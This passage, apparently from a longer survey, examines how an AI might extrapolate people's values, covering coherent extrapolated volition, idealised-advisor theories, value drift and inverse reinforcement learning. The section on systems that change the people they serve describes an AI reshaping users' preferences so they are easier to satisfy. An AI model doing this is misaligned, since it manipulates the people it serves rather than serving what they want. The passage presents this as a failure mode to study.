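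The arguments can cause trouble even if they are unsound. An AI might come across one after its makers have finished training it, and change its values as a result. Training it on a few good debunking arguments could also backfire. An AI that has learned to reject favouritism towards our species because that favouritism has tribal origins might go on to reject the special importance of friends and family.

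Dale and Saad would rather such an AI changed its values too little than too much, so long as people can correct it later. They argue that a powerful AI that wrongly abandons a good value could do permanent harm, while people have time to fix a failure to update. They suggest a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They have not tested this idea, and they acknowledge that it assumes acting is riskier than waiting. Their caution is also risky, as they recognise elsewhere in the paper, because humanity's moral record is poor enough that preserving its present values could be a catastrophe too.

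### Consequences for extrapolation

The last-standard argument is partly right. The cellist's love of playing can't fail in the way her preference for the park flat did, because she doesn't love playing as a means to something else. Final values are immune to the kind of error that people use those values to correct in their preferences, but they aren't immune to all error. On all three views, a person's other values can outweigh a final value, and if realists are right, it can also be wrong by a standard that the person has never accepted.

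The consequences for extrapolation depend on which view is true. Greif describes a man who once belonged to the Ku Klux Klan and now deeply regrets it. An AI with all the facts could have worked out what he wanted while he was still a member. If his racism rested on false beliefs about other people, the extrapolation would have removed it, and everyone could agree that this was a correction. If he had the facts right but cared more about kindness and equality than he admitted, a constructivist would expect extrapolation to remove his racism too. A subjectivist who corrects only factual errors would be left with two conflicting wants and would need another way to weigh them.

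But he may have been a racist at heart, holding no false beliefs and valuing nothing else enough to outweigh his racism. A subjectivist or a Humean constructivist then has to say that an extrapolation preserving his racism was accurate. Greif objects that, on Street's theory, the man would be wrong to regret his past, since he had no reason at the time to leave the Klan. On these views, an AI that extrapolated his values ten years later would reach a different result, and neither result would be a mistake.

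A Kantian constructivist would take the racist result as a sign that the AI had stopped before working out what the man was already committed to. A realist would say that the AI might have extrapolated him perfectly and still arrived at something evil. She could defend extrapolation only if she had reason to think that people who know more and reason better tend to recognise what is good. Otherwise she would want a check on the result that didn't come from the man.

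## How extrapolation changes preferences and values

To work out what the former Klansman would have wanted if he had known more, an AI would have to imagine a changed version of him. Its designers would have to decide what to change, what to leave alone, and which of that version's attitudes to act on. Philosophers who define a person's good or reasons by idealisation have to make the same decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists several of their answers, including full information, vivid awareness of everything relevant, and faultless deliberation.

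### Three ideal selves

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tests a person's desires by what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. She brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, without anyone bribing or lecturing her. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. For example, someone who fears all dogs because one bit her as a child might lose the fear after thinking often enough about how rarely dogs bite.

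But what an informed person wants for herself may be useless to someone less informed. She has no wish to look anything up, while the actual person may badly need to. Peter Railton avoids this problem by making the informed self an advisor. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, who has full knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, though he isn't thirsty himself.

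Michael Smith also appeals to the advice of an idealized self, but one that is more thoroughly altered. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Full rationality requires true beliefs and correct deliberation, which includes making her desires fit together under principles that justify them. Smith later applied this to Watson's example of a losing squash player. A fully rational player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. The actual player might hit his opponent with the racquet if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court.

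| | What changes in the person | Which attitude counts |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | She confronts the facts vividly and repeatedly | Her desires that survive |
| Railton | She has full information and makes no errors about means | What she would want her actual self to want |
| Smith | She has the relevant true beliefs and deliberates correctly | What she would want her actual self to do |

The three could disagree about the Klansman. If he were still racist after learning all the facts, Brandt would have to call his racism rational. Smith thinks fully rational people would all converge on the same desires, so if the Klansman stayed racist while others did not, Smith would conclude that at least one of them was not yet fully rational.

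### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky's proposal is to idealise everyone at once and have an AI act on the result. It is separate from *normative extrapolated volition*, the moral theory that calling something right means that extrapolation would favour it. Someone could reject that theory and still think the proposal is a fair way to use a very powerful AI.

Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition in what he called poetic terms, as our wish under certain improvements. The definition has eight clauses.

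| Clause | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Add facts, such as which box holds Fred's diamond |
| "thought faster" | Add time and intelligence. After another week, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig might see that three ropes and a teddy bear will do |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Make the changes to people's characters that they would make themselves |
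| "had grown up farther together" | Imagine people influencing each other, instead of each developing alone in a padded cell |
| "converges rather than diverges" | Leave options open where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | Act where people's wishes agree, taking account of strength as well as numbers |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Count only the desires that a person would want it to count |
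| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Allow the procedure to rewrite or replace itself |

The seventh clause is the hardest to pin down. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to be consistent under reflection, so the person it produces should approve of what went into it. Let S be the set of Fred's desires that the AI counts, and let W(S) be the set that Fred, extrapolated from S, would want it to count. The clause can be read as requiring that W(S) = S. But more than one set may satisfy this condition, just as the man who was ashamed of his attraction to men would have been glad afterwards of whichever treatment he had.

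Yudkowsky also proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, but complain indignantly if he didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At short distance he would readily agree, and at long distance he would find the result incomprehensible. Fred's change of heart about killing Steve lay between the two.

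The wish to be a better person can increase or reduce spread, the unpredictability of a person's extrapolated choices. Someone who can't decide what sort of person to become may be unpredictable in many smaller decisions. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

Spread and muddle, like distance, weaken the case for acting more than the case for holding back. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, but he wouldn't have it fill their lives with cheesecake on that basis. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the AI would leave the problem pending rather than guess, and would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

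To combine people's wishes, the AI would give more weight to strong and settled ones, so a firm preference of 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled preference of 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* acknowledges in a note added in 2023 that the details matter a great deal. In one scheme for bargaining between conflicting views, a randomly chosen party becomes dictator if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a problem with this scheme if 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose the others value heaven at 1, nothing at all at 0, and hell at −100. The fallback is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them, so they would do better to hand over the whole future in exchange for being left out of hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the scheme.

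Under Arbital's proposal, the AI would leave pizza toppings alone if people's extrapolated wishes about them conflicted. If the wishes didn't even agree that people should survive, the designers should suspect that they had picked a silly way to extrapolate. This advice is sensible, but it relies on the designers' own idea of a reasonable answer. Arbital also reserves the whole proposal for an AI built after the first attempts, once people know how to give a machine very complicated aims.

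### From means to ends, and from ends to new ends

Luke Muehlhauser complained that Yudkowsky used one word, "extrapolation", for two operations. One works out better means to a person's present ends, and the other works out what new ends she would reach from them through reflection and other changes to her mind. Yudkowsky knew the distinction but thought the 2004 proposal was too general to need it.

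The formula used for Fred shows what separates them. Let P′ be the person's corrected beliefs and V′ her new ends.

Better means: U(a) = Σ P′(o | a) × V(o)

New ends: U(a) = Σ P′(o | a) × V′(o)

The roadworks changed only the cellist's P. Suppose she then spends a year nursing her father and comes to care more about looking after people and less about performing. She has to choose between a concert career and a job in a hospice. The scores below are invented.

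| | Concert career | Hospice job |
|---|---|---|
| V, before the year of nursing | 9 | 4 |
| V′, after it | 5 | 8 |

Before that year, she would have chosen the career, but now she chooses the hospice. The change leaves her 5 points worse off by V, because she gets 4 instead of 9, and 3 points better off by V′, because she gets 8 instead of 5. Whenever two sets of ends rank different options highest, a switch from either set to the other is a loss by the set being replaced. If V stays fixed, we can check a correction by asking whether she gets more of what she already wanted, but if V changes, that check gives one answer by the old ends and another by the new ones.

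Much of extrapolation is of the second kind, though this is easy to overlook. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) gives eight examples of people whom idealisation seems to correct. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Denny is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000, though he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would want to donate. Harriet wishes she didn't enjoy the thought of her co-worker suffering. Carlsmith thinks that only Alfred's case is straightforwardly a mistake about means, and suspects that people find idealisation attractive partly because they take the other cases to be like his.

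Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, count the second kind of extrapolation as an advantage. They want to avoid fixing an AI's goals at what people want today, because this would end moral progress. They also hope that reflection would make people's values simpler and more consistent, and sometimes bring different people's values closer together. If Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. But the values of a bored or frightened person may also be simple and consistent, so simplicity can't be what makes a change count as progress.

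To illustrate the problem, Arbital imagines ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. They should leave room for people to change their minds, but letting values change at random could be just as bad. They also couldn't tell the AI to follow whatever people will believe in a thousand years, because people might have ruined their minds by then by tinkering with them. Arbital proposes accepting only changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

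### When facts change what people want

J. David Velleman objected to this criterion in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), arguing that a fact has no single proper effect on a person's desires because its effect depends on how she represents it. Denny can read that his money would save several lives, or he can watch a film about one of the children. The film may move him more, but a film about a young pianist might have moved him the other way. Vividness alone isn't a reliable guide. Allan Gibbard noted that someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside other people's stomachs might no longer want to eat with them, and few would say this corrected the person's preferences.

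Brandt could reply that Denny should see every film and read every report, though the order may still matter. Denny might trust the second film less because of how the first affected him. Ten films can be shown in more than 3.6 million orders, and his settled desires could depend on the order even though he learns the same facts each time, which is called *path dependence*.

A further difficulty, which David Sobel considers in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), is that people may have to live a certain life to know what it is like. Suppose an advisor must compare the cellist's life with that of an Amish farmer who has never known any other way to live. If she lives as the cellist first, she can't then experience the farm as the farmer does, because she will remember the concert halls. We could wipe her memory between lives and restore everything at the end, but she would then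 have to judge all the lives at once, and we would still need to explain where the tastes she judges them by come from.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that people need a particular character to appreciate a particular life. A timid person and a bold one would appreciate different things about a year at sea. To appreciate every life fully, the advisor would need many incompatible characters. If she had some new character instead, the actual person could reasonably ask why her tastes should count for him.

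These objections are strong against an advisor who ranks all possible lives, but weak against Lonnie-Plus, who only has to know what dehydration does. Other cases fall in between. For example, a nurse who used to be a musician can say something useful about both lives even if she remembers the first imperfectly. So a defender of ideal advisors can give up the complete ranking and keep many smaller comparisons. Denny's choice would still be a problem, because he already has the main facts.

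True information can look like brainwashing. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. After reading it, he would say that it had shown him a better way to live. Carlsmith considers a test for brainwashing that he discussed with Carl Shulman, which is whether the same persuasion would have worked with any other content. A speaker who could convince people of anything would fail this test. But growing up in a town would also fail to some extent, since children get attached to whichever town they grow up in. And the novel might pass, because it may work only because of its particular content.

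### Looking for a standard

David Enoch asks in *Why Idealize?* (2005) why a subjectivist should want any of these improvements. We trust someone about the time if she has a good watch, because a good watch tracks the actual time. A realist can likewise say that people in ideal conditions are better at noticing what is good. A subjectivist thinks there is no such independent fact to notice. She could say that idealising gives more plausible results, but Enoch considers that ad hoc if nothing else in her view explains why it should.

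Sobel replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that people's concerns are about things as they really are, and that information helps them respond to those things instead of to a false picture. This seems right about Alfred, who cared about a conscious puppy and didn't have one. His reply gives subjectivists a reason to correct people's beliefs, but not to give Denny more empathy or to ask him when he is calm instead of passionate. A subjectivist needs some other standard for those changes, and could look for it in the person's values, his wants about his wants, or the procedure itself.

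A person might choose to accept only the changes that his present values favour. Carlsmith compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a slot in its design. If we made Clippy far better informed, we could confirm that its values had survived by checking that the slot still held the same words. But then we could learn what Clippy values just by reading the slot, without idealising it. People have no such slot, and much of the point of idealising them is to turn a tangle of attitudes into a coherent set of values. A man's existing attitudes can rule out some changes, as when almost everything he cares about gives him reason not to become cruel. But where his values conflict, they don't yet determine what would count as preserving them.

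*Higher-order wants.* We could instead let Denny's wishes about his own character decide. He may be torn about those too, wishing to be both more generous and more devoted to his art. Carlsmith adds that if these wishes fix the procedure, nothing is left to correct them. A man might favour a method of reflection, then begin to doubt it when he learns that it would make him give up something he cherishes. That seems sensible, but he can't revise the method if his current wishes about it are final.

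We could also test a procedure by asking whether people who had gone through it would choose it again, but this test is far too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing, because it led him to make paperclips. We could have a second procedure check the first, but we might then want a third to check the second. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step, and sees no reason to stop there rather than at a hundred copies or a billion years.

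Muehlhauser and Helm propose *reflective equilibrium*, in which general policies and particular preferences adjust to each other until they agree. This has the advantage that neither automatically overrides the other. But someone still has to choose how much weight to give a simple principle when it clashes with a strong intuition. In physics, researchers can check which weighting leads to true predictions. A subjectivist has no such outside test, because on that view the equilibrium itself makes a value correct.

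### The galaxy-sized advisor

If no standard picks out one procedure, a person may have many idealised selves who want different things. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something no present human can understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

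Galaxy Joe may know something wonderful, or he may have become a stranger, so Rosati's question about the advisor's authority is much harder to dismiss here than in Lonnie's case. Carlsmith also asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog should consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog. Most people would find this absurd, and it isn't obvious why the same extrapolation should have so much more authority when it starts from a human.

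One reply is that the procedures might converge. Perhaps almost any version of Carlsmith who understood enough would want much the same things, whatever order he learned the facts in. Nobody knows whether this is true. Another reply is that the procedures needn't converge completely. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and if almost none would, he has good reason to think it would be a mistake. If he would also find nearly all the worlds these selves wanted wonderful, it might not matter much which self he listened to.

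A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealising in small steps. We might first imagine ourselves safe from extinction and the more destructive conflicts, and let those safer selves decide how to idealise further. Many people would trust such selves more than they trust themselves now. The commenter admits that this approach becomes less useful once the obvious problems are gone, and that even the first steps can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

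Carlsmith concludes that his idealised selves are advisors he doesn't have to obey. When a friend was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. On this view, choosing whom to trust is partly a way of creating oneself. That seems a good way for a person to treat the results of idealisation. An AI acting for someone can't make this choice without taking it away from them, but it could leave the matter open until they chose, much as Yudkowsky's clause about convergence requires.

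### Seven Armstrongs

Small steps can still add up to a drastic change in values. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines seven successive versions of himself. The first wants to be more altruistic, and an AI grants his wish. Later versions extend their concern more evenly and more widely, first to all sentient creatures, then to everything alive, and eventually to objects in general. The seventh wants to destroy all life because living things destroy other things.

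Each version approves of the next, but the first is appalled by the last. This is consistent because each version judges only the next step, using values that the previous step has already changed. If a procedure required consent at every stage, each version would therefore give it. Armstrong doesn't accept the seventh version's values merely because they developed from his own, since he thinks torture could also make him accept almost any values. He would rather change the process now that he knows its outcome.

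Critics objected that the steps are badly reasoned. It may be hard to say exactly where sentience begins, but it doesn't follow that all living things are equally sentient, and a more intelligent Armstrong should notice this. The objection is fair for this particular story. In the comments on Armstrong's post, Yudkowsky agreed that extrapolation should not work like this, then imagined an AI asking him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule that prohibits it. Another commenter continued the imagined exchange, with a man who isn't clever enough to answer asking the AI to make him smarter. The AI agrees and asks him for a general rule about which upgrades are safe.

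One rule would give the first Armstrong a veto. Before changing anyone's values, the AI would work out where the change would eventually lead and ask whether the person accepts that outcome now. This would prevent the first Armstrong from being turned into the seventh. But the commenter who proposed the rule conceded that a profound racist would also veto every path that ended his racism. Lukas Gloor made a similar objection, imagining an eighteenth-century man who refuses rights to black people because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Gloor thinks the first Armstrong should have no vote until he has gone through all the arguments.

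A compromise is to let the first and seventh Armstrongs argue, and accept the result only if the first is convinced. This allows for growth and gives the starting person some protection. But it would have to exclude hypnosis and manipulation, so someone must already be able to tell persuasion from mind control. If the AI instead limited a person to two or three steps before asking him again, he couldn't go far wrong in a single round, but he still might over many rounds.

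Armstrong suggests looking at the procedure as a whole. If people started with ten trillion different sets of values and all ended up at one of a thousand, he would take this as a sign that the procedure was determining the result more than their original values were. A commenter replied that good endpoints may simply be rarer than starting points, as good solutions to a problem usually are. Counting the starting points and endpoints can't show which explanation is right, because reasoning and indoctrination can both make people agree.

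### Systems that change the people they serve

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) focus on systems that actually change people, rather than only imagining how they might change. They point to people who become obsessed fans after a weekend of video recommendations, and to users who come to depend emotionally on AI therapists or partners. Even asking people what they want can affect the answer, as it did with the students who priced and chose bets. Research that Kanwal and Tran review also suggests that choosing something can make people value it more, especially if their initial preference was weak.

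Kanwal and Tran describe four layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. All of them can change, at different speeds. The central idea of their model is that a system's actions affect both the world and the person who evaluates it. In simplified notation, where *s* is the state of the world, *a* the system's action and *t* the time:

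s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

V(t+1) = g(V(t), s(t), a(t))

A system that tries to score well by V(t+1) can either improve the world or change what the person wants into something easier to provide. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an extreme case, in which a powerful machine told to satisfy human desires rewires everyone to want nothing except lying on the ground. A music service could do a milder version of this by teaching the cellist to prefer whatever music it has most of.

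Holding V fixed would remove this temptation, but it would also rule out the influence of teachers, friends and good books. Kanwal and Tran instead want systems to keep people's changing values coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed on reflection, while leaving people able to act for themselves. These are reasonable aims, and evidence of manipulation is easier to look for in a real system's behaviour than in an imagined future. Endorsement is a weaker safeguard, since all of Armstrong's versions except the last endorsed what came next. After several years with the music service, the cellist may sincerely endorse her new tastes, but the service will have helped form the judgement she uses. An auditor could ask what she would have thought of them before she subscribed, but she would have judged them by the tastes she had then, and might have rejected music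 she has since learned to love for good reasons.

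## Inferring what people care about from what they choose

An auditor who wanted to know what the cellist cared about before she joined the music service might have only a list of what she had played. AI researchers have worked on this kind of inference since 1998, when Stuart Russell posed the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a system searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for doing this and recognised that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward function that scores every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because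 it makes all behaviour equally good.

### From choices to rewards

To work backwards from choices, a system needs a model of how wants produce them. It could assume that people always take the best option, but then it couldn't make sense of someone who slips even once. Many researchers use the *Boltzmann* model instead, in which people are more likely to choose an option the better it is for them:

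P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′)), summed over all the available options c′

U(c) is the expected total reward of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Pac-Man reaches a junction in his maze with a fruit on the left, worth 3 to him, and a pellet on the right, worth 1. If β is 0, he picks at random. If β is 1, he goes left 88% of the time, and if β is 3, he almost always does.

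The system runs this in reverse, inferring rewards from choices. If Pac-Man goes left 88 times in 100, the system takes the natural logarithm of 88/12 and calculates that β times the difference in reward is about 2. The fruit could be worth 2 more than the pellet to a player with a β of 1, or 1 more to a more consistent player with a β of 2.

His mistakes help the system learn how strongly he prefers the fruit. If he had gone left every time, the system would have learned that he prefers the fruit but not by how much. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove similarly that when people judge which of two stretches of behaviour is better, a system with unlimited data can learn more about the reward from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones. But this holds only if the noise follows the Boltzmann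 form exactly, and real people's mistakes seldom do.

The model allows for occasional mistakes but misreads habitual ones as preferences. If a smoker lights up every morning against his own judgement, the model infers that he would rather smoke than abstain.

### If Pac-Man could see every ghost

Suppose Pac-Man can see only along straight corridors. After watching thousands of games, a program might sum up his play in three rules:

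- If a ghost is in view, move away from it.
- If a fruit is in view and no ghost is, move towards the fruit.
- Otherwise, keep going.

A program that follows these rules will play just as he does, which is enough for many purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a system can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function.

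But we might want to know what Pac-Man would do if he could see every ghost in the maze, and we can't work this out from the rules. If we apply the rule about visible ghosts to all of them, he will run from ghosts on the far side of the maze and may never eat again. If we apply it only to the ghosts he can see now, he will walk round a corner into one we know is there.

To do better, the program has to separate what he likes from what he believes. Suppose a fruit is worth 10 to him and capture is worth −100, and he thinks there is a 5% chance that a ghost is round the corner. By the formula used for Fred and the diamond, going for the fruit is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so he goes. Going would be worth −100 if he knew the ghost was there, so he would turn back, and 10 if he knew it was far away.

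His moves around corners don't determine these numbers. He would also go for the fruit if he thought a ghost was there half the time but capture was worth only −5, since 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The Pac-Man who dreads capture would give up nine fruits to avoid it, while the one who barely minds it wouldn't give up one. We could try to tell them apart by watching what he does when a ghost is in plain view. If he abandons a fruit to escape, we can infer that capture is worse for him than losing the fruit, but this assumes that he runs away from things he dislikes.

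### The same moves with opposite wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They describe an agent by two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a *policy* π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation:

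p(R) = π

They then assume the best case for the observer, who already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. The observer can predict every move, so more observation would add nothing.

Even so, any reward function at all could be the right one. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π regardless, and this planner fits the observations perfectly. There is also a simple way to reverse an explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then −p applied to −R gives the same moves as p applied to R. Here is what this means for Pac-Man, with invented scores:

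| How he plans | What he wants | How an AI should help |
|---|---|---|
| He does what gets him the most reward | Fruit +1, capture −1 | Bring him fruit and keep the ghosts away |
| He does what gets him the least reward | Fruit −1, capture +1 | Take away the fruit and lead him to a ghost |
| He follows fixed rules whatever the reward | Everything 0 | Nothing the AI does makes any difference to him |

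All three explanations predict that he will eat fruit and run from ghosts. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper includes another explanation, in which he gets points for acting exactly as he does. If that explanation is right, he already plays perfectly and needs no help.

An AI can't protect itself by hedging either. Suppose it must bring Pac-Man either a fruit or a ghost. If it brings the fruit and he secretly wants to be caught, he gets −1 when he could have had +1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 1 whichever he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the observations makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

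### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and a Pac-Man who longs for death but is perfectly bad at dying sounds needlessly complicated. Surprisingly, he isn't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

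1. Any planner and reward function that fit Pac-Man's moves can be used to generate the moves. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the moves themselves.
2. Given that program, it takes only a few more lines to add "ignore the reward" and set the reward to zero. So this explanation is about as short as any explanation can be.
3. Given a program for the sensible explanation, it takes only two minus signs to produce the reversed one. So these two are about equally short.

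The sensible explanation, "he likes fruit and hates capture", can be as short as the silly ones, but not much shorter. It is far shorter than a table of his moves in every possible position, but the shortest program for those moves doesn't need a table. It can calculate where a fruit-lover would go and then attach a reward of zero to the result.

Armstrong and Mindermann think the sensible explanation of human choices is less simple than its rivals, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment they discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible model of a person would have to include details like these and label them as errors. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais gambles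 in 1974, people gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

This last part of the case is a conjecture. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could rig a language to make any favoured explanation short. But simplicity has to single out the sensible explanation, and the two minus signs are enough to show that it doesn't.

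Some obvious repairs fail too. Silly explanations remain competitive even if we penalise slow programs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the examples in the table, but it wouldn't rule out using one silly explanation in half of the maze and a different one in the other half.

People's wants may still be knowable, since we guess each other's wants all the time and our guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which we can't learn from observation alone. One plausible assumption is that people usually do things that help them get what they want. Probably no one would object to this assumption, and it rules out the interpretation that Pac-Man wants to die.

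Ruling out crazy explanations of people's choices is much less help with ordinary disputes. When Leonard Savage changed his answer to one of the Allais gambles, he may have corrected a mistake or made a new one, and both explanations assume that he was roughly rational. An AI would still have to choose between reasonable explanations like these, which recommend different ways of helping.

Looking inside the agent might settle some of these cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could hold except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. If she wants the money, she must have been relying on her cards, which suggest she will probably win. If she is in love with Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she must have been relying on his confidence, which suggests he has the tens. Examining her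 brain might reveal which evidence she used. But a program doing this would need labels for which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour, and we don't have those labels.

### When the maze changes

If we assume that Pac-Man plays well, we can rule out reversed planners, but his reward function may still be ambiguous. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about the best behaviour doesn't identify the reward behind it.

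Suppose a person in a maze can reach the fruit only by going left around a wall. "Reach the fruit" and "go left" explain the person's moves equally well. If someone then rebuilds the maze so that the only route goes right, a system that learned "reach the fruit" from those moves will go right, but one that learned "go left" will walk into a wall.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran almost exactly this experiment. Their system learned a reward function from demonstrations of an agent going round the left side of a wall to reach a goal. They then used that reward to train a new agent in a maze where the way round was on the right. When the learned reward could depend only on the agent's location, the new agent consistently reached the goal. When it could also depend on the agent's action, the new agent tried to follow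 the old path, which was now blocked.

In a second test, they taught a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. With the location-type reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled with its two hind legs. It averaged 130 over five runs, while an ant that copied the original behaviour scored −59. But an ant trained on the true reward scored 316, so the transfer lost a good deal of performance.

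Not every ambiguity is dangerous. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which changes to a reward function never affect the best behaviour. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is adding a bonus of the following form, where *s* is the square Pac-Man leaves, *s′* is the square he reaches, Φ is any score we like to give the squares, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less:

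R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonus Pac-Man gets for entering a square is cancelled by what he loses on leaving it. Over a whole game, only the score of his starting square is left, and that is the same whatever route he takes. Bonuses that don't cancel like this can teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), describes how researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

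The formula gives the bonus for the square Pac-Man reaches. The system in the maze experiment could instead give a bonus for turning left, because left used to lead somewhere good, and it kept that bonus when left led to a wall. Fu and colleagues prove that making the reward depend only on location avoids this problem, provided that the true reward also depends only on location and the environment meets a technical condition. Rewarding only location is reasonable for a robot in a maze, but people also care about how they get somewhere. A woman who won't lie to get a job cares about the lying as well as the job. We could treat "has lied" as part of her location, but only if we already knew it mattered to her.

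Skalse and colleagues found a worse problem. Suppose the floor is slippery, so when Pac-Man turns left he reaches the fruit 80% of the time and slides into an empty corridor the other 20%. Turning right always gets him something worth 7.

| | Fruit | Empty corridor | Turn left on the slippery floor | Turn left once the floor is dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 10 |
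| Rival reward | 5 | 20 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 | 5 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards make turning left worth 8, so watching him there cannot distinguish them. Once the floor is dry, turning left is better under the true reward and turning right is better under the rival. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose results have changed, and any value you choose, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment.

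The theorem describes a worst case. It shows that a learning system could pick a bad reward function, not that it will, and it holds only if the reward can depend on what an action happens to lead to. The worst case is still worrying because extrapolation means applying what was learned to new environments.

Watching Pac-Man in more mazes would help with some of these ambiguities:

| Two explanations of the same moves | Could they disagree about how to help him in a new maze? | Would watching him in more mazes tell them apart? |
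|---|---|---|
| One reward is double the other | No | No |
| One adds a bonus for the square he reaches, which he pays back on leaving | No | No |
| One adds a bonus for turning left | Yes | Yes |
| One moves reward between the possible results of an action | Yes | In part |
| One reverses both his reward and his planning | Yes | No |

So watching him in more places can reduce every ambiguity in the table that matters, except the one about whether he is trying to get what he wants.

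### Inferring wants from other wants

No one could observe a person's choices in every situation an AI might create, so the AI would have to infer what the person wants in the rest. Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the *value generalization problem*. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that an AI could solve it because people's values have a rational structure. We want most things because of what we think they lead to. For example, de Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had to run away from one there. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health.

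His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. He proposes a formula for the value V(o) of any outcome *o*:

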